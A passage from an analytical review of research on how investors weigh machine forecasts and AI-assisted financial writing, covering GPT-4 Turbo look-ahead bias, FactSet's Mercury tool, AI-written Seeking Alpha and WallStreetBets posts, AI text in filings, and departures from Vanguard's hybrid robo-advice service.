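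Li and colleagues centred their two-year sample on 30 April 2023, when the model's training data ended. The model's forecasts were worse after that date. Before it, the model may have had what they call a "time-traveler's advantage". Because it was trained on later documents, it may pick up hints in an old press release's wording about what happened next, and it may apply methods of analysis that nobody had developed when the release was published. This leak is subtler than the one in the random forest and harder to remove, because removing information from a trained language model is harder than deleting a row from a table. The model's confidence did not systematically fall after the cutoff, so an investor could not have used it to tell that the forecasts had got worse.

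GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old, and current models would probably do better. But the cutoff problem applies to any language model that forecasts from memory, so a model's accuracy on dates before its training ended is weak evidence of its accuracy on later dates. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of Gemini by collecting its forecasts in advance.

### Whose forecast the price reflects

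Sorting shares by bias is one way to infer what investors believed. Watching what happens when a company reports its earnings is another, because the price should then respond only to the part that investors had not expected. Suppose their forecast was a blend, E = wH + (1 − w)M, where H is the analysts' forecast, M is the machine's and w is the weight on the analysts. If A is the earnings reported and P the share price, the abnormal return around the report is

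return = c + b(A − E)/P

where b is how strongly prices respond to a surprise and c is a constant. Because A − E = (A − M) + w(M − H), this becomes

return = c + b(A − M)/P + bw(M − H)/P

Dividing the second coefficient by the first therefore gives w.

Ham estimated this using abnormal returns over the three days around each report. The first coefficient was about 0.34 and the second 0.07, so w was about 0.2. Suppose analysts forecast that Alder Pumps will earn 30 cents next quarter, the machine forecasts 20 cents, and the company reports 22. An investor who relied on the analysts' forecast would be disappointed, and one who relied on the machine's would be pleased. With a weight of 0.2 on the analysts' forecast, investors would have expected 22 cents, so the price should not move.

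The ideal weight on analysts' forecasts is zero, because the best machine forecast already takes them into account. Investors therefore relied a little too much on analysts, but far less than if they had taken the forecasts at face value. The weight on analysts was about 0.05 for companies with above-median institutional ownership and 0.26 for the rest. The method is weakened by the fact that the researchers picked the best machine after seeing how all 3,024 had performed, although the same design choices performed best in each decade. *Expectations Matter*, the published version, concludes that prices correct most of analysts' predictable bias and that the remaining correction can take up to nine months.

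### Why a pricing error need not be a rejection

The nine-month delay looks like the effect of a discount, but investors could discount machine forecasts only if they had them, and for most of the period few did. The statistician Leo Breiman published the random forest in 2001, 15 years into the sample that van Binsbergen and colleagues used, so an investor in 1990 could not have rejected its forecasts. Some professionals did have other machine-learning programs. Ham cites Thomas Bass's book *The Predictors* as evidence that the bank UBS used machine learning in the 1990s. But Ham acknowledges that the heavy weight on machine-like forecasts doesn't prove that investors used such programs. Experienced fund managers may instead have learned to mark down optimistic forecasts.

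Investors who did have access to machine forecasts also had good reasons for caution. Since 80% of the designs were less accurate than the analysts, an investor who didn't know which design features mattered would probably have chosen a model with worse forecasts than the free consensus. Historical tests were a poor guide to which models were good. If a test that accidentally used future data could get past the referees of a leading finance journal, a fund manager was right to doubt a vendor's equally impressive results.

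Trading costs may have kept investors from correcting some of these errors, as they may have with the robo-analysts' buy recommendations. In the random-forest study, the shares with the most forecast bias were disproportionately small and volatile, and investors had to sell them short to profit from their decline. Ham also found the machine's largest advantage among small companies, so the most valuable corrections were probably among the most expensive to trade on.

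## Brokerage reports written with FactSet's AI tool

Investors never saw the machine forecasts in the studies above, but they do see brokerage analysts' reports, which many analysts now prepare with AI tools and publish under their own names. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied the effects of one such tool, FactSet's Mercury. FactSet sells financial data and software to banks, brokerages and fund managers. Mercury, launched on 14 December 2023, is an assistant built on large language models that answers plain-language questions from FactSet's databases and draws charts. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet contained more material and came out faster, but their earnings forecasts were less accurate and there was less trading around them. The drop in trading could reflect a discount on AI-assisted analysis, but readers had almost no way of telling which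 reports AI had helped to write, and the drop disappears in some versions of the comparison.

### Comparing reports by the data they cite

The sample contains 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, written by 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages. Five brokerages issued nearly 80% of the reports, and JPMorgan alone issued more than a third. The researchers kept only reports with a new earnings forecast so they could measure its accuracy. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the distinct information sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two students checked 198 passages and found mistakes in about 3% of the sources, 11% of the topics and 9% of the methods.

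The study uses difference-in-differences and estimates

outcome = a + λ·FactSet + δ·(FactSet × Post) + controls + e

where FactSet is 1 if the report cites FactSet as a data source and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 if it appeared after Mercury's launch. The coefficient λ measures the gap that already existed between reports that cited FactSet and other reports, and δ measures how much that gap changed after the launch. The controls allow for the publication date, the analyst, the company in each year and the brokerage in each year. If a company has a difficult year, for instance, all the reports on it are affected and δ should not change.

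The study's weak point is that the researchers observed citations of FactSet rather than use of Mercury. They searched each report for lines such as "Source: FactSet", which analysts routinely print under charts and tables. An analyst who downloaded a share price from FactSet therefore counts as exposed to AI, while one who drafted a whole report with ChatGPT and cited Bloomberg does not. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as the effect of exposure to FactSet after it added AI.

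FactSet's announcements suggest that few analysts had Mercury at first. FactSet (2023) launched it as a beta for junior bankers and was developing it with some of its banking clients. The company had nearly 8,000 clients at the time. Xue and colleagues write that subscribers got Mercury at no extra cost, but that FactSet's preview programme for AI products had reached only a little over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year. Some of the 21 brokerages may have been among those 50 or so. FactSet (2024) announced a version for its whole platform on 21 November 2024, after the study's data end, and WatersTechnology's *FactSet launches conversational AI for increased productivity* gave its release date as early 2025.

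Xue and colleagues argue that misclassified reports make their estimates too small. This is true if Mercury caused the changes, but some of the changes would then be hard to believe. Reports that cited FactSet gained about 4.9 information sources, on a base of about 19. If only a quarter of those reports involved Mercury, each would have needed about 20 extra sources, which would double the usual number. Something else may have changed in 2024 among the analysts who cited FactSet, whose share of reports rose from about 25% before the launch to nearly 50% by the end of the sample. The researchers ruled out a general improvement in data services, because reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar change.

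### Richer reports, worse forecasts

After the launch, reports that cited FactSet had 26% more information sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods, relative to other reports. The largest gains were in sources for charts, industry topics and forecasting methods. Part of the increase is due to longer reports, since the gain in sources cited in the text falls from 2.3 to 0.9 among reports of similar length. The reports did not become more repetitive or harder to read. They also came out sooner. The share published within three days of an earnings announcement rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 29%.

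Xue and colleagues measured accuracy relative to other analysts:

accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of all analysts' errors

where the other forecasts come from the previous 90 days. Suppose that the median forecast for Alder Pumps misses by 10 cents, that one analyst misses by 8 cents, and that the standard deviation is 4 cents. That analyst's accuracy is 0.5. The study found a fall of 0.157 in reports that cited FactSet, which for Alder would mean missing by about 8.6 cents instead of 8. The average score in the sample was 0.435, so the typical forecast in the affected reports was still better than the median of the previous 90 days.

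### Trading around the reports

The study measures market reaction by trading volume, not returns. Abnormal volume is the share of a company's stock traded each day over the three trading days centred on the report, minus the same figure for an earlier 30-day period, both adjusted for market-wide trading. It averaged 0.60%. For reports that cited FactSet, it fell by 0.127 percentage points after the launch, or 21% of the average. For a company with 100 million shares, that is about 127,000 fewer shares traded a day.

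The researchers repeated the comparison in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That description fits the accuracy results but not the volume results.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Change in abnormal volume |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | −0.157 | −0.127 |
| Reports reweighted to make the two groups alike | −0.201 | −0.143 |
| Same analyst covering the same company | −0.097 | −0.126 |
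| Same company, analyst and brokerage within a month | −0.184 | −0.025 |
| Analysts who cite FactSet against those who never do | −0.100 | −0.016 |
| Brokerages that cite FactSet against those that never do | −0.074 | −0.024 |

The last three changes in volume are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly comparison is about as precise as the main one, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 16%. Trading volume is measured per company, so two reports on the same company on the same day share one figure. The main comparison adjusts for a company's average trading in a year but not for its busy and quiet months, so the 21% change may partly reflect when analysts cited FactSet.

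Even a robust fall in trading volume would be hard to interpret, because prices can move with little trading if all investors change their minds in the same direction, and heavy trading can reflect disagreement. The study does not measure whether prices reacted less to these reports or drifted afterwards.

### Overloaded attention

Xue and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to analysts' limited attention. An AI tool makes information easy to find, but the analyst still has to check it, decide what matters and settle on one forecast. Li and colleagues similarly suggest in their study of GPT-4 Turbo that the difficulty may move from processing information to evaluating the model's output.

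If this account is right, accuracy should have fallen most among busy analysts, and it did. It fell by 0.174 among analysts who followed many companies and did not fall detectably among those who followed few. It fell by 0.191 in small teams and 0.020 in large ones. It fell by 0.205 on days when an analyst revised forecasts for two or more companies, compared with 0.066 on other days. The contrasts for team size and busy days are weak, since neither is significant at the 5% level even on a one-tailed test.

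The researchers then trained a random forest, the method van Binsbergen and colleagues used, on much of the same information: the positive and negative signals in each report, 16 figures about the company and the recent consensus forecast. They trained it on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The forest's typical error was 1.85, against 2.14 for the analysts. In these tests the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 in reports that cited FactSet after the launch, while the forest's did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information was still good and that people had trouble using it.

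This is suggestive, but the forest's inputs also included the consensus forecast and the company's accounts, so its accuracy could have held steady even if the reports' contents had become worse. The researchers also tested directly whether the signals in the reports still predicted later earnings. They found no decline, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out the loss of half the predictive power. And because they split the data at random rather than by date, the forest could train on data from later years than those it was predicting, a form of the look-ahead bias that undermined the earlier random-forest study. They acknowledge this and say their sample is too short to avoid it.

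Contradictory evidence in the reports explains very little of the loss in forecast accuracy. Reports that cited FactSet contained more conflicting signals after the launch, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. But conflict rose by 0.016, and each unit of conflict was associated with a 0.256 fall in accuracy. Multiplying the two gives 0.004, less than 3% of the total loss of 0.157.

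Other studies find that AI helps analysts. Kimbrough and colleagues found that brokerages with more AI made more accurate forecasts, partly because AI reduced the effect of decision fatigue, which is close to the opposite of overload. Bertomeu and colleagues found that analysts in Italy who had used ChatGPT became less accurate when the country banned it for a month in 2023. Xue and colleagues suggest that the results differ because ChatGPT takes over routine work and frees attention, whereas Mercury gives the analyst more to read. The preprint *Too Much of a Good Thing?* offers another possible explanation. It found that moderate use of AI improved analysts' forecasts but heavy reliance weakened the benefit.

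### Analysts' own reluctance

Analysts themselves were wary of AI. Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) surveyed 190 analysts at 140 firms for *Artificial intelligence in the equity research industry*. About 55% worried about accuracy or bias, and nearly as many cited a lack of technical expertise or organisational support. Only 17 of the 190 named better forecasts as a benefit.

Xue and colleagues cite this survey as showing that 58% of analysts were reluctant to adopt generative AI, but Christ and colleagues report 58% as the share who used AI at least "a little". Both descriptions may be partly right, since most analysts had tried AI but few relied on it. The average level of use was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal), which implies an average of about 2.3 among those who used it at all.

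Analysts used AI mainly to summarise text and collect data, and fewer than 3% used it primarily to produce independent forecasts. The less accurate forecasts in the FactSet study were therefore probably the analysts' own, based on material that software had helped them gather.

### Whether readers could tell

A client who opened one of these reports in 2024 saw the same "Source: FactSet" line as in 2022. Xue and colleagues describe no disclosure of AI use in the reports, and could only infer it from the citations. As a check, they looked for signs of machine writing. The wording of reports that cited FactSet did not become significantly more predictable after the tool's launch. Predictability varied slightly less from sentence to sentence, and the detection program GPTZero flagged somewhat more of the reports in a small sample, but neither result was significant at the 5% level. If tests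 on so many reports could barely detect a difference, a fund manager reading one report probably didn't notice it.

Many investors have doubts about AI, and 54% of the AI users in a survey by Blankespoor and colleagues were worried about its reliability. But few readers had reason to apply those doubts to these reports in particular. Some clients may have heard about the tool from a brokerage's sales staff or guessed that it was used, but that could hardly explain a difference between reports that cite FactSet and reports that cite Bloomberg.

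The fall in trading, if it is real, is therefore a response to the content of the reports. Investors may have responded less because the forecasts were less accurate, as the benchmark for the right weight recommends. Xue and colleagues prefer to explain the fall by overload, meaning that readers also struggled to process longer and more mixed reports. In that case investors would be missing useful information because they lacked time, not because they distrusted machines. Of the two explanations, only overload should lead to a delayed price movement.

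Readers did know the source in an experiment by Stradi and Verdickt, which klementoninvesting summarises in *do you trust ai forecasts*. Participants rated a human's forecast as slightly more credible than a machine's or a combination of the two. Those who knew more about AI or investing trusted the machine more than the human. Professional clients who read brokerage reports are probably more like these knowledgeable participants, so they would be less likely to have a strong aversion to AI-written reports even if they had known the source.

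### Which parts of a report investors respond to

A content effect is plausible only if investors respond to what reports contain. Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, measured this response for 122,252 reports on the largest US companies from 2000 to 2023, nearly all written before generative AI. Lv used a language model to turn the text of each report into 5,120 numbers that represent its meaning. Lv then fitted a regression on earlier reports to predict a share's abnormal return over the three days around publication from these numbers, and tested it on reports from 2015 to 2023.

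The text explained 10.2% of the variation in abnormal returns. Changes in the analyst's recommendation, earnings forecast and price target explained 9.0%, and the two together explained 12.3%. The difference between the text and the numerical changes is not significant at the 5% level, but the combination is clearly better than either alone, so the text contains information that the numbers don't. Removing every number from the text did not weaken the result. A simple measure of whether the tone was positive or negative explained only about 3%. These are associations, and some of the price movement may come from news that prompted the report. However, Lv excluded reports issued on the day of an earnings announcement and found that the text explained much more than the transcript of the company's latest earnings call.

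Analysis of a company's income statement accounted for about two-thirds of the text's explanatory power. Financial ratios, the case for investing and valuation supplied most of the rest, and the remaining topics added little or nothing. AI-era reports that cited FactSet gained the most in industry topics, charts and forecasting methods. If investors still respond mainly to an analyst's interpretation of earnings, much of the added material may have made reports longer without giving readers more reason to trade. Lv's method covers only text, though, so it can't show whether better charts matter.

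Brokers' clients are using AI too. *Broker Research Licensing Emerges as AI's Biggest Buy-Side Bottleneck* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 35 of the world's largest asset managers, 77% of which had deployed generative AI across their organisations. They ranked brokers' research above earnings transcripts and market data as the content they most wanted to feed into their AI systems, but licences often prevented it. One analyst told Christ and colleagues of checking that an AI system summarised a report's recommendations accurately. If overload did reduce trading in 2024, the effect should shrink as more clients use AI to read reports, because software can process long reports without fatigue.

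## AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha

Readers of brokerage reports could not see when FactSet's tool had been used, and detection software found little sign of it. Detection works better on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis of shares, because some contributors had a chatbot write much of their text. Researchers can therefore compare how investors react to AI-assisted and human articles. In one study, trading rose about half as much after AI-assisted articles as after human ones. In another, the tone of AI articles predicted the following week's returns better than the tone of human articles did. If both results are right, investors gave the AI articles too little weight, but the second result is fragile.

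### How the site works

David Jackson, a former Morgan Stanley analyst, founded Seeking Alpha in 2004. Its contributors include traders, economists, academics and financial advisers. According to *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025), more than 60 editors review submissions, usually taking 10 to 24 hours on a weekday, and contributors must disclose their holdings in the companies they cover. Contributors receive a fixed fee for each article plus an amount that depends on how many paying subscribers view it. According to the site's own marketing figures, the average retail user has $1.5 million to invest.

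Seeking Alpha articles mattered to investors before chatbots existed. *The Democratization of Investment Research* (2018) found that net buying by retail investors predicted a company's returns about twice as strongly on days when the site published research on it.

For *Generative AI Use by Capital Market Information Intermediaries*, forthcoming in the Journal of Accounting Research, Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou ran about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles through detection programs, including Originality.ai and GPTZero. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, the AI-assisted share rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't. Seeking Alpha then equated AI use with plagiarism and enforced a ban in 2023. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the AI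 share began to drop in December 2023 and settled at around 3% after March 2024.

Contributors used AI mostly where research was hardest. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that an article was 22% more likely to be AI-written when its author had not covered the company in the previous six months. AI use was also higher for small companies and for those with few analysts or little recent news. AI and human articles therefore tended to cover different sorts of companies, which complicates any comparison of how investors reacted to them.

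### Trading in the ten minutes after publication

Bradshaw and colleagues compared trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared. Volume rose by 15.6% after human articles and by 8.0% after AI-assisted ones. Prices also moved less after AI-assisted articles, which drew fewer comments and were less likely to be chosen as Editor's Picks.

The ten-minute window has a clear advantage over the three-day window in the FactSet study, because other news is much less likely to arrive during it. The editors' queue also helps, since an author who submits an article hours before publication can't time it to a sudden price movement.

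But ten minutes is also short for a reader. The average Seeking Alpha article in the sample used by Hirshleifer and colleagues has 1,454 words, which takes about six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Many people who traded in the window must have relied on the headline, the summary or the author's name. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) found that an article's influence on trading depends on features that readers can see without reading the text. AI articles on the site contained fewer images and numbers than human ones, so some readers may have passed over them at a glance. The Editor's Picks are better evidence that the AI articles were of lower quality, because the editors review articles in full. However, an editor who suspects AI use may mark an article down for that reason.

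AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site drew significantly stronger reactions than those by people who had joined in the months just after ChatGPT's launch. This suggests that readers did not reject all machine prose alike. However, veterans also have followers and a track record, so they would probably have drawn more trading than newcomers even without AI. Comparing the same contributors' articles from before and after they adopted AI would better isolate the tool's effect.

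### Coverage of neglected companies

An author who switched entirely to AI would need to publish almost twice as many articles to produce the same total rise in trading (15.6/8.0 = 1.95). Adopters published only a third more, so judged by trading alone, AI made these authors less useful to readers.

The extra articles partly offset this by covering more companies. At the peak of AI use, the site covered about 47% of companies, up from about 40%. Many of the additions were small companies that had attracted little research, and a company nobody was writing about would otherwise have had no article rather than a better one. Bradshaw and colleagues estimate that the wider coverage improved liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price, by 5% to 6%. News also reached share prices faster.

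The rise in coverage may partly reflect the recovery in share prices in 2023, since recoveries tend to bring investors and writers back. But independent evidence supports the link between coverage and liquidity. *The Democratization of Investment Research* examined companies that lost Seeking Alpha coverage for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Their bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell, widened.

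These results are compatible with investors giving the AI articles roughly the weight they deserved. The articles drew a little trading, which a weak article on a neglected company can justify.

### Whether the articles were right

Hirshleifer and colleagues tested whether the tone of articles predicted later returns, using 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles from December 2022 to December 2024. They measured an article's tone as

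tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

so an article with 60 positive words and 40 negative ones scores 0.2. GPTZero gave each article a probability, AI, of being wholly or partly machine-written. They then estimated

return = b₁(AI × tone) + b₂·AI + b₃·tone + controls + e

where the return is the share's return above the market's over the next five trading days. The coefficient b₃ measures how well the tone of a human article predicts returns, and b₁ measures how much better or worse an AI article does.

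In human-written articles, an increase of one standard deviation in optimism was associated with a return about 0.15% lower over the following week. For an article that was certainly AI-written, the same increase was associated with a return 0.35 percentage points higher than for a human one, which implies a gain of about 0.2%. More than 40% of the AI articles' advantage therefore comes from the negative association in human articles. The gain did not reverse in the next five days, as it would have if the articles had only pushed prices up temporarily.

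The two studies agree on much else. Their estimates of peak AI use are almost identical, at 13.5% and 13.7%, and both found fewer comments on AI articles. Hirshleifer and colleagues put the drop at 6% to 7%. Both also link AI to better liquidity: in the second study, bid-ask spreads were about 5% narrower in the five days after an AI article. The studies seem to conflict on whether AI articles were informative, but they define the word differently. Bradshaw and colleagues call an article informative if investors react to it, while Hirshleifer and colleagues call it informative if its tone predicts later returns. Together, a weak reaction on publication and a later drift in the predicted direction look like a discount.

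The drift is too uncertain to support that conclusion. In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, a draft of the same paper from five months earlier, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that AI content did not predict future returns. They found that the link between tone and returns on the day of publication was nearly four times as strong on days with AI articles, which suggests that investors acted on these articles at once. The later draft tests the articles one by one instead, and a result that appears in one reasonable test but not another needs to be confirmed with new data.

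Even if the drift is real, few investors could have profited from it. The average effective spread on the companies Seeking Alpha covered was 0.41%, roughly the cost of buying a share and selling it again. That is more than the 0.2% drift associated with an unusually optimistic AI article, so trading costs could explain a slow adjustment here, as with the robo-analysts' recommendations.

Retail investors may still have benefited when they were going to trade anyway. On days with an AI article, a one-standard-deviation increase in their net buying predicted an extra return of 0.43 percentage points over the next week. On days with a human article, it predicted 0.05 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. But AI articles appeared on only 0.24% of the company-days in the sample, and the investors who bought may have been responding to something other than the article.

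### WallStreetBets

WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with more than 13 million subscribers, is known for jokes and very risky trades. Posts appear immediately and without review. Hirshleifer and colleagues applied the same detector to 64,848 posts and comments there. The AI share rose more slowly than on Seeking Alpha, to about 7% by the end of 2024.

Users of the forum turned to AI more after surges of buying by retail investors, when a post was 44% to 55% more likely than average to be AI-written. They did not use it more when they wrote about unfamiliar companies. The tone of comments followed the tone of AI posts two to three times as closely as it followed the tone of human posts. Trading volume and volatility were higher in the five days after AI posts.

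The researchers also looked at what they call lottery events, in which a share has its best day in 21 trading days and that day's return ranks in the top tenth of the market. The odds of a lottery event in the next five days were 44% higher after an AI post. If the usual probability were 5%, the probability after an AI post would be about 7%. Human posts had no significant association with these events.

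In the paper's 2026 version, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe the pattern as "reasoning enhancement" on Seeking Alpha and "belief distortions" on WallStreetBets. They attribute the contrast to differences between the sites, including Seeking Alpha's editors and more sophisticated readers. This is plausible, but the sites also differ in the companies discussed and the length of posts, and two sites are too few to tell which difference matters. The direction of cause on WallStreetBets is also unclear. If people use AI to write about shares that are already attracting a crowd, some of the later volatility would have happened anyway.

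The evidence from WallStreetBets still counts against a general aversion to machine-written analysis. Trading was heavier after AI posts, and commenters echoed those posts more. If investors there made a mistake, they probably gave the posts too much weight.

### Detection errors and hidden use

Both studies depend on software that estimates whether a text was written by a person or by AI. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite tests by Jabarian and Imas in which GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1% of human passages of medium or greater length and missed at most 5% of AI ones. When Hirshleifer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 articles and posts written before ChatGPT, together with AI imitations, it was right 98% of the time.

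Errors at these rates matter much more when AI use is rare than when it is common. If a detector makes errors at exactly those maximum rates and flags 13.5% of articles, the true share is about 13.3%, and around 6% of the flagged articles are human. Removing them would lower the rise in volume after AI articles from 8.0% to about 7.5%, which would slightly widen the gap with human articles. If the detector flags only 3%, as after the ban, about a third of the flagged articles are human. Much of the 1.6% starting point in Bradshaw and colleagues' estimate could also be false alarms. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that most of their Seeking Alpha results held only before the ban, and suggest that too few AI articles remained afterwards for a reliable test.

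A larger problem is that detectors examine only the finished text. An author who asks a chatbot to analyse a company's accounts and then writes the article unaided counts as human, and so may one who thoroughly rewrites a machine's draft. The articles labelled as AI-assisted therefore probably overrepresent careless use. If so, the weak reaction to them is little guide to how investors respond when a knowledgeable author uses AI and leaves no trace. The ban made this worse by giving contributors a reason to hide their AI use, so the 3% share in 2024 is a poor estimate of how many were still using it.

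Readers saw no label either, so a source effect is possible only if they recognised or suspected machine writing. Some probably did. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Cong and colleagues in which lenders on a peer-to-peer loan site relied less on borrowers' descriptions with a ChatGPT-like sameness once that sameness became detectable. These lenders may have disliked machine text, or they may have inferred that a borrower who used a template was revealing less. Suspicion of machine writing and a fair judgment of quality would also look the same in the Seeking Alpha data.

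Around May 2025, Seeking Alpha gave premium subscribers an "Analyze with AI" feature that writes a report on a company. This allows a cleaner test, because subscribers who use the feature know that a machine wrote the analysis. Researchers could compare their trading after reading it with trading by readers of similar human reports.

### Company filings and earnings calls

Companies write with AI as well, and investors appear to react less when they do. Giulia Redigolo of Esade business school and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan analysed more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US companies' filings from 2019 to 2024. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports that AI-generated sentences became 38% more common after ChatGPT's launch. Filings that used more AI were shorter and easier to read, but more repetitive and less specific to the company. After their release,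 trading volume was lower, prices reacted less, and information took longer to reach prices in the first few minutes. The researchers suggest that standard language makes new facts harder to spot, or that investors have learned to expect little from these sections and stopped reading them closely. The second explanation could involve a source effect, but one based on a reasonable expectation about content. Because the rise was only 38%, the detector must also have been flagging many sentences before ChatGPT existed, so some of the supposed AI text is probably formulaic human prose, which investors had reason to skim long before 2022.

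In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) used two commercial detectors to study earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. AI-like text became more common in managers' prepared remarks but not in their live answers, as would be expected if the detectors were picking up genuine AI use. Share returns followed the tone of the ordinary text more closely than that of the AI-like text. But the AI-like text was also more positive on average and more common among smaller, younger companies, so investors may have been discounting routine optimism from firms with short records.

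## When clients leave Vanguard's automated portfolio service

Unlike most readers of AI-assisted reports and articles, clients of a robo-adviser know that they are using a machine, so their decisions to stay or leave could reveal an aversion to it. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, followed about 55,000 clients of a hybrid advice service between January 2014 and March 2018. Clients left less often when their human adviser was good at keeping other clients, especially after losses.

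The paper's April 2023 version, then titled *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*, identified the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. It used client departures to estimate how much a good human adviser reduces three kinds of aversion to the software. The 2025 version confirms that the human adviser matters, but its new estimates cast doubt on much of what the earlier version concluded about algorithms.

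### How clients got their advisers

The clients had managed their own Vanguard accounts before joining. On average, they were 64 years old and had been customers for almost 14 years, and the median client had about $479,000 in the service a year after signing up. A new client reported age, income, investment horizon and preferences, and the software drew up a financial plan and a portfolio made mostly of index funds. It used five "glide paths", or schedules for changing the mix of shares and bonds over time, and two of them covered about 96% of clients. A human adviser then explained the plan and helped with matters such as taxes and debt.

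The advisers had almost no influence on the portfolios. After the researchers controlled for a client's age or the share of the portfolio in equities, the adviser's identity explained almost none of the difference in returns. Some advisers kept more clients than others, but they didn't do so by picking better investments.

A scheduling system paired new clients with advisers by matching the times when a client could take an introductory call with the times when advisers were free, and Vanguard tried to balance advisers' workloads. The comparison would be misleading if Vanguard had instead chosen advisers to suit clients, for example by sending nervous clients to its most experienced staff. All advisers had the same target number of clients, according to *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi 2023), a set of slides on the study. Clients with more than $500,000 had their own adviser,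 and the rest used a pool.

Assignment to advisers is not quite random, since a client who is free only on Monday mornings can meet only the advisers who work then. But the two groups of clients looked similar before they joined. Clients whose advisers had better retention were about a year younger (64.5 versus 65.7) and slightly less likely to be men (58% versus 62%), with no significant difference in wealth or past returns. Controlling for these characteristics barely changed the results.

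Greig and colleagues measured an adviser's skill by the share of clients who stayed. Counting a client's own departure would guarantee that low-rated advisers lost more clients, so they rated the adviser separately for each client, leaving that client out. Suppose an adviser has 50 clients and five leave. The rating is 45 out of 49, or 92%, for a client who left, and 44 out of 49, or 90%, for a client who stayed. Advisers above the median rating count as high-retention and the others as low-retention. Because the rating depends only on other people's decisions, it can predict a client's departure only through the adviser or through something else the adviser's clients share, such as having lived through the same bad month. The 2025 version controls for the date down to the week, and the gap between the two groups of advisers stays the same.

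### Discomfort, pessimism and uncertainty

In the 2023 version's model, clients cannot observe the service's quality, meaning the average return it earns above what they would earn elsewhere. Three things can make them reluctant to use it. Discomfort is an ongoing dislike of dealing with an algorithm, whatever it earns. Pessimism is a low initial expectation of the service's quality. Uncertainty is a lack of confidence in that expectation, so one bad result can change it a great deal. A human adviser can affect all three but not the service's true return.

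Clients update their expectations by the rule used earlier to blend two forecasts, weighting the initial belief and the latest result by their precision. In the simplest form of the model, the client decides only once, after seeing one result, and leaves if

φ − [τ₀ / (τ₀ + τ_y)]·m₀ − [τ_y / (τ₀ + τ_y)]·y + ξ ≥ 0

Here φ is the extra return the client needs to make up for the discomfort, m₀ is the extra return the client expected at the start, and y is the extra return the service has delivered. τ₀ is the precision of the initial belief, and τ_y is the precision of one result as a guide to quality. The random shock ξ stands for every other reason to leave or stay, such as a sudden need for cash.

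Suppose a client has φ = 1% and m₀ = 4%, there is no shock (ξ = 0), and the portfolio has just done 5 percentage points worse than the alternative (y = −5%). If the client's initial belief is as precise as the new result (τ₀ = τ_y), the belief and the result each get a weight of one half. The sum is 1 − 2 + 2.5 = +1.5, and the client leaves. If the initial belief is nine times as precise (τ₀ = 9τ_y), the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is 1 − 3.6 + 0.5 = −2.1, and the client stays. The less certain client would leave after any result of −2% or worse, and the more certain one only after −26% or worse.

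Discomfort or pessimism can make even the confident client leave. After the same −5% result, raising φ from 1% to 3.5% brings the sum to +0.4, and cutting m₀ from 4% to 1% brings it to +0.6. A researcher who sees only that the client left cannot tell which was responsible. Uncertainty is easier to isolate because only uncertainty changes how strongly departures respond to returns.

### How much a good adviser helped

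After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of those with low-retention advisers. The table shows the percentage of clients who left each month, by adviser and by recent returns. The first row comes from the 2023 version and the others from the 2025 version, which uses the returns on clients' own portfolios instead of market returns.

| Measure of poor returns | Low-retention, good returns | Low-retention, poor returns | High-retention, good returns | High-retention, poor returns |
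|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market fell last month | 0.369 | 0.505 | 0.283 | 0.296 |
| Client's portfolio fell last month | 0.447 | 0.584 | 0.345 | 0.353 |
| Client's average return since joining is negative | 0.442 | 0.620 | 0.335 | 0.432 |

When returns were good, high-retention advisers cut departures by about 23% in every row, from 4.43% a year to 3.40% in the first. The estimate stays about the same when the data or method changes, so it is probably the most reliable number in the study.

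The effect on uncertainty is less certain. In the first row, a falling market raised monthly departures by 0.136 percentage points among clients of low-retention advisers and by 0.013 points among clients of high-retention ones, a 90% smaller increase. Using the model, the 2023 version infers that the variance of clients' initial beliefs is also 90% lower, and so concludes that a good adviser removes over 90% of the uncertainty component. But given sampling error alone, the reduction could be as small as about 43%. In the table's last row, where poor returns mean a loss since joining, it is only 46%. The 2025 version also fits a fuller model to clients' first 15 months, in which the initial beliefs of high-retention advisers' clients are as firm as if they had watched about 20 years of returns, against 12 years for the other clients. This makes the variance of their beliefs about 40% lower,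 less than half the reduction in the first estimate.

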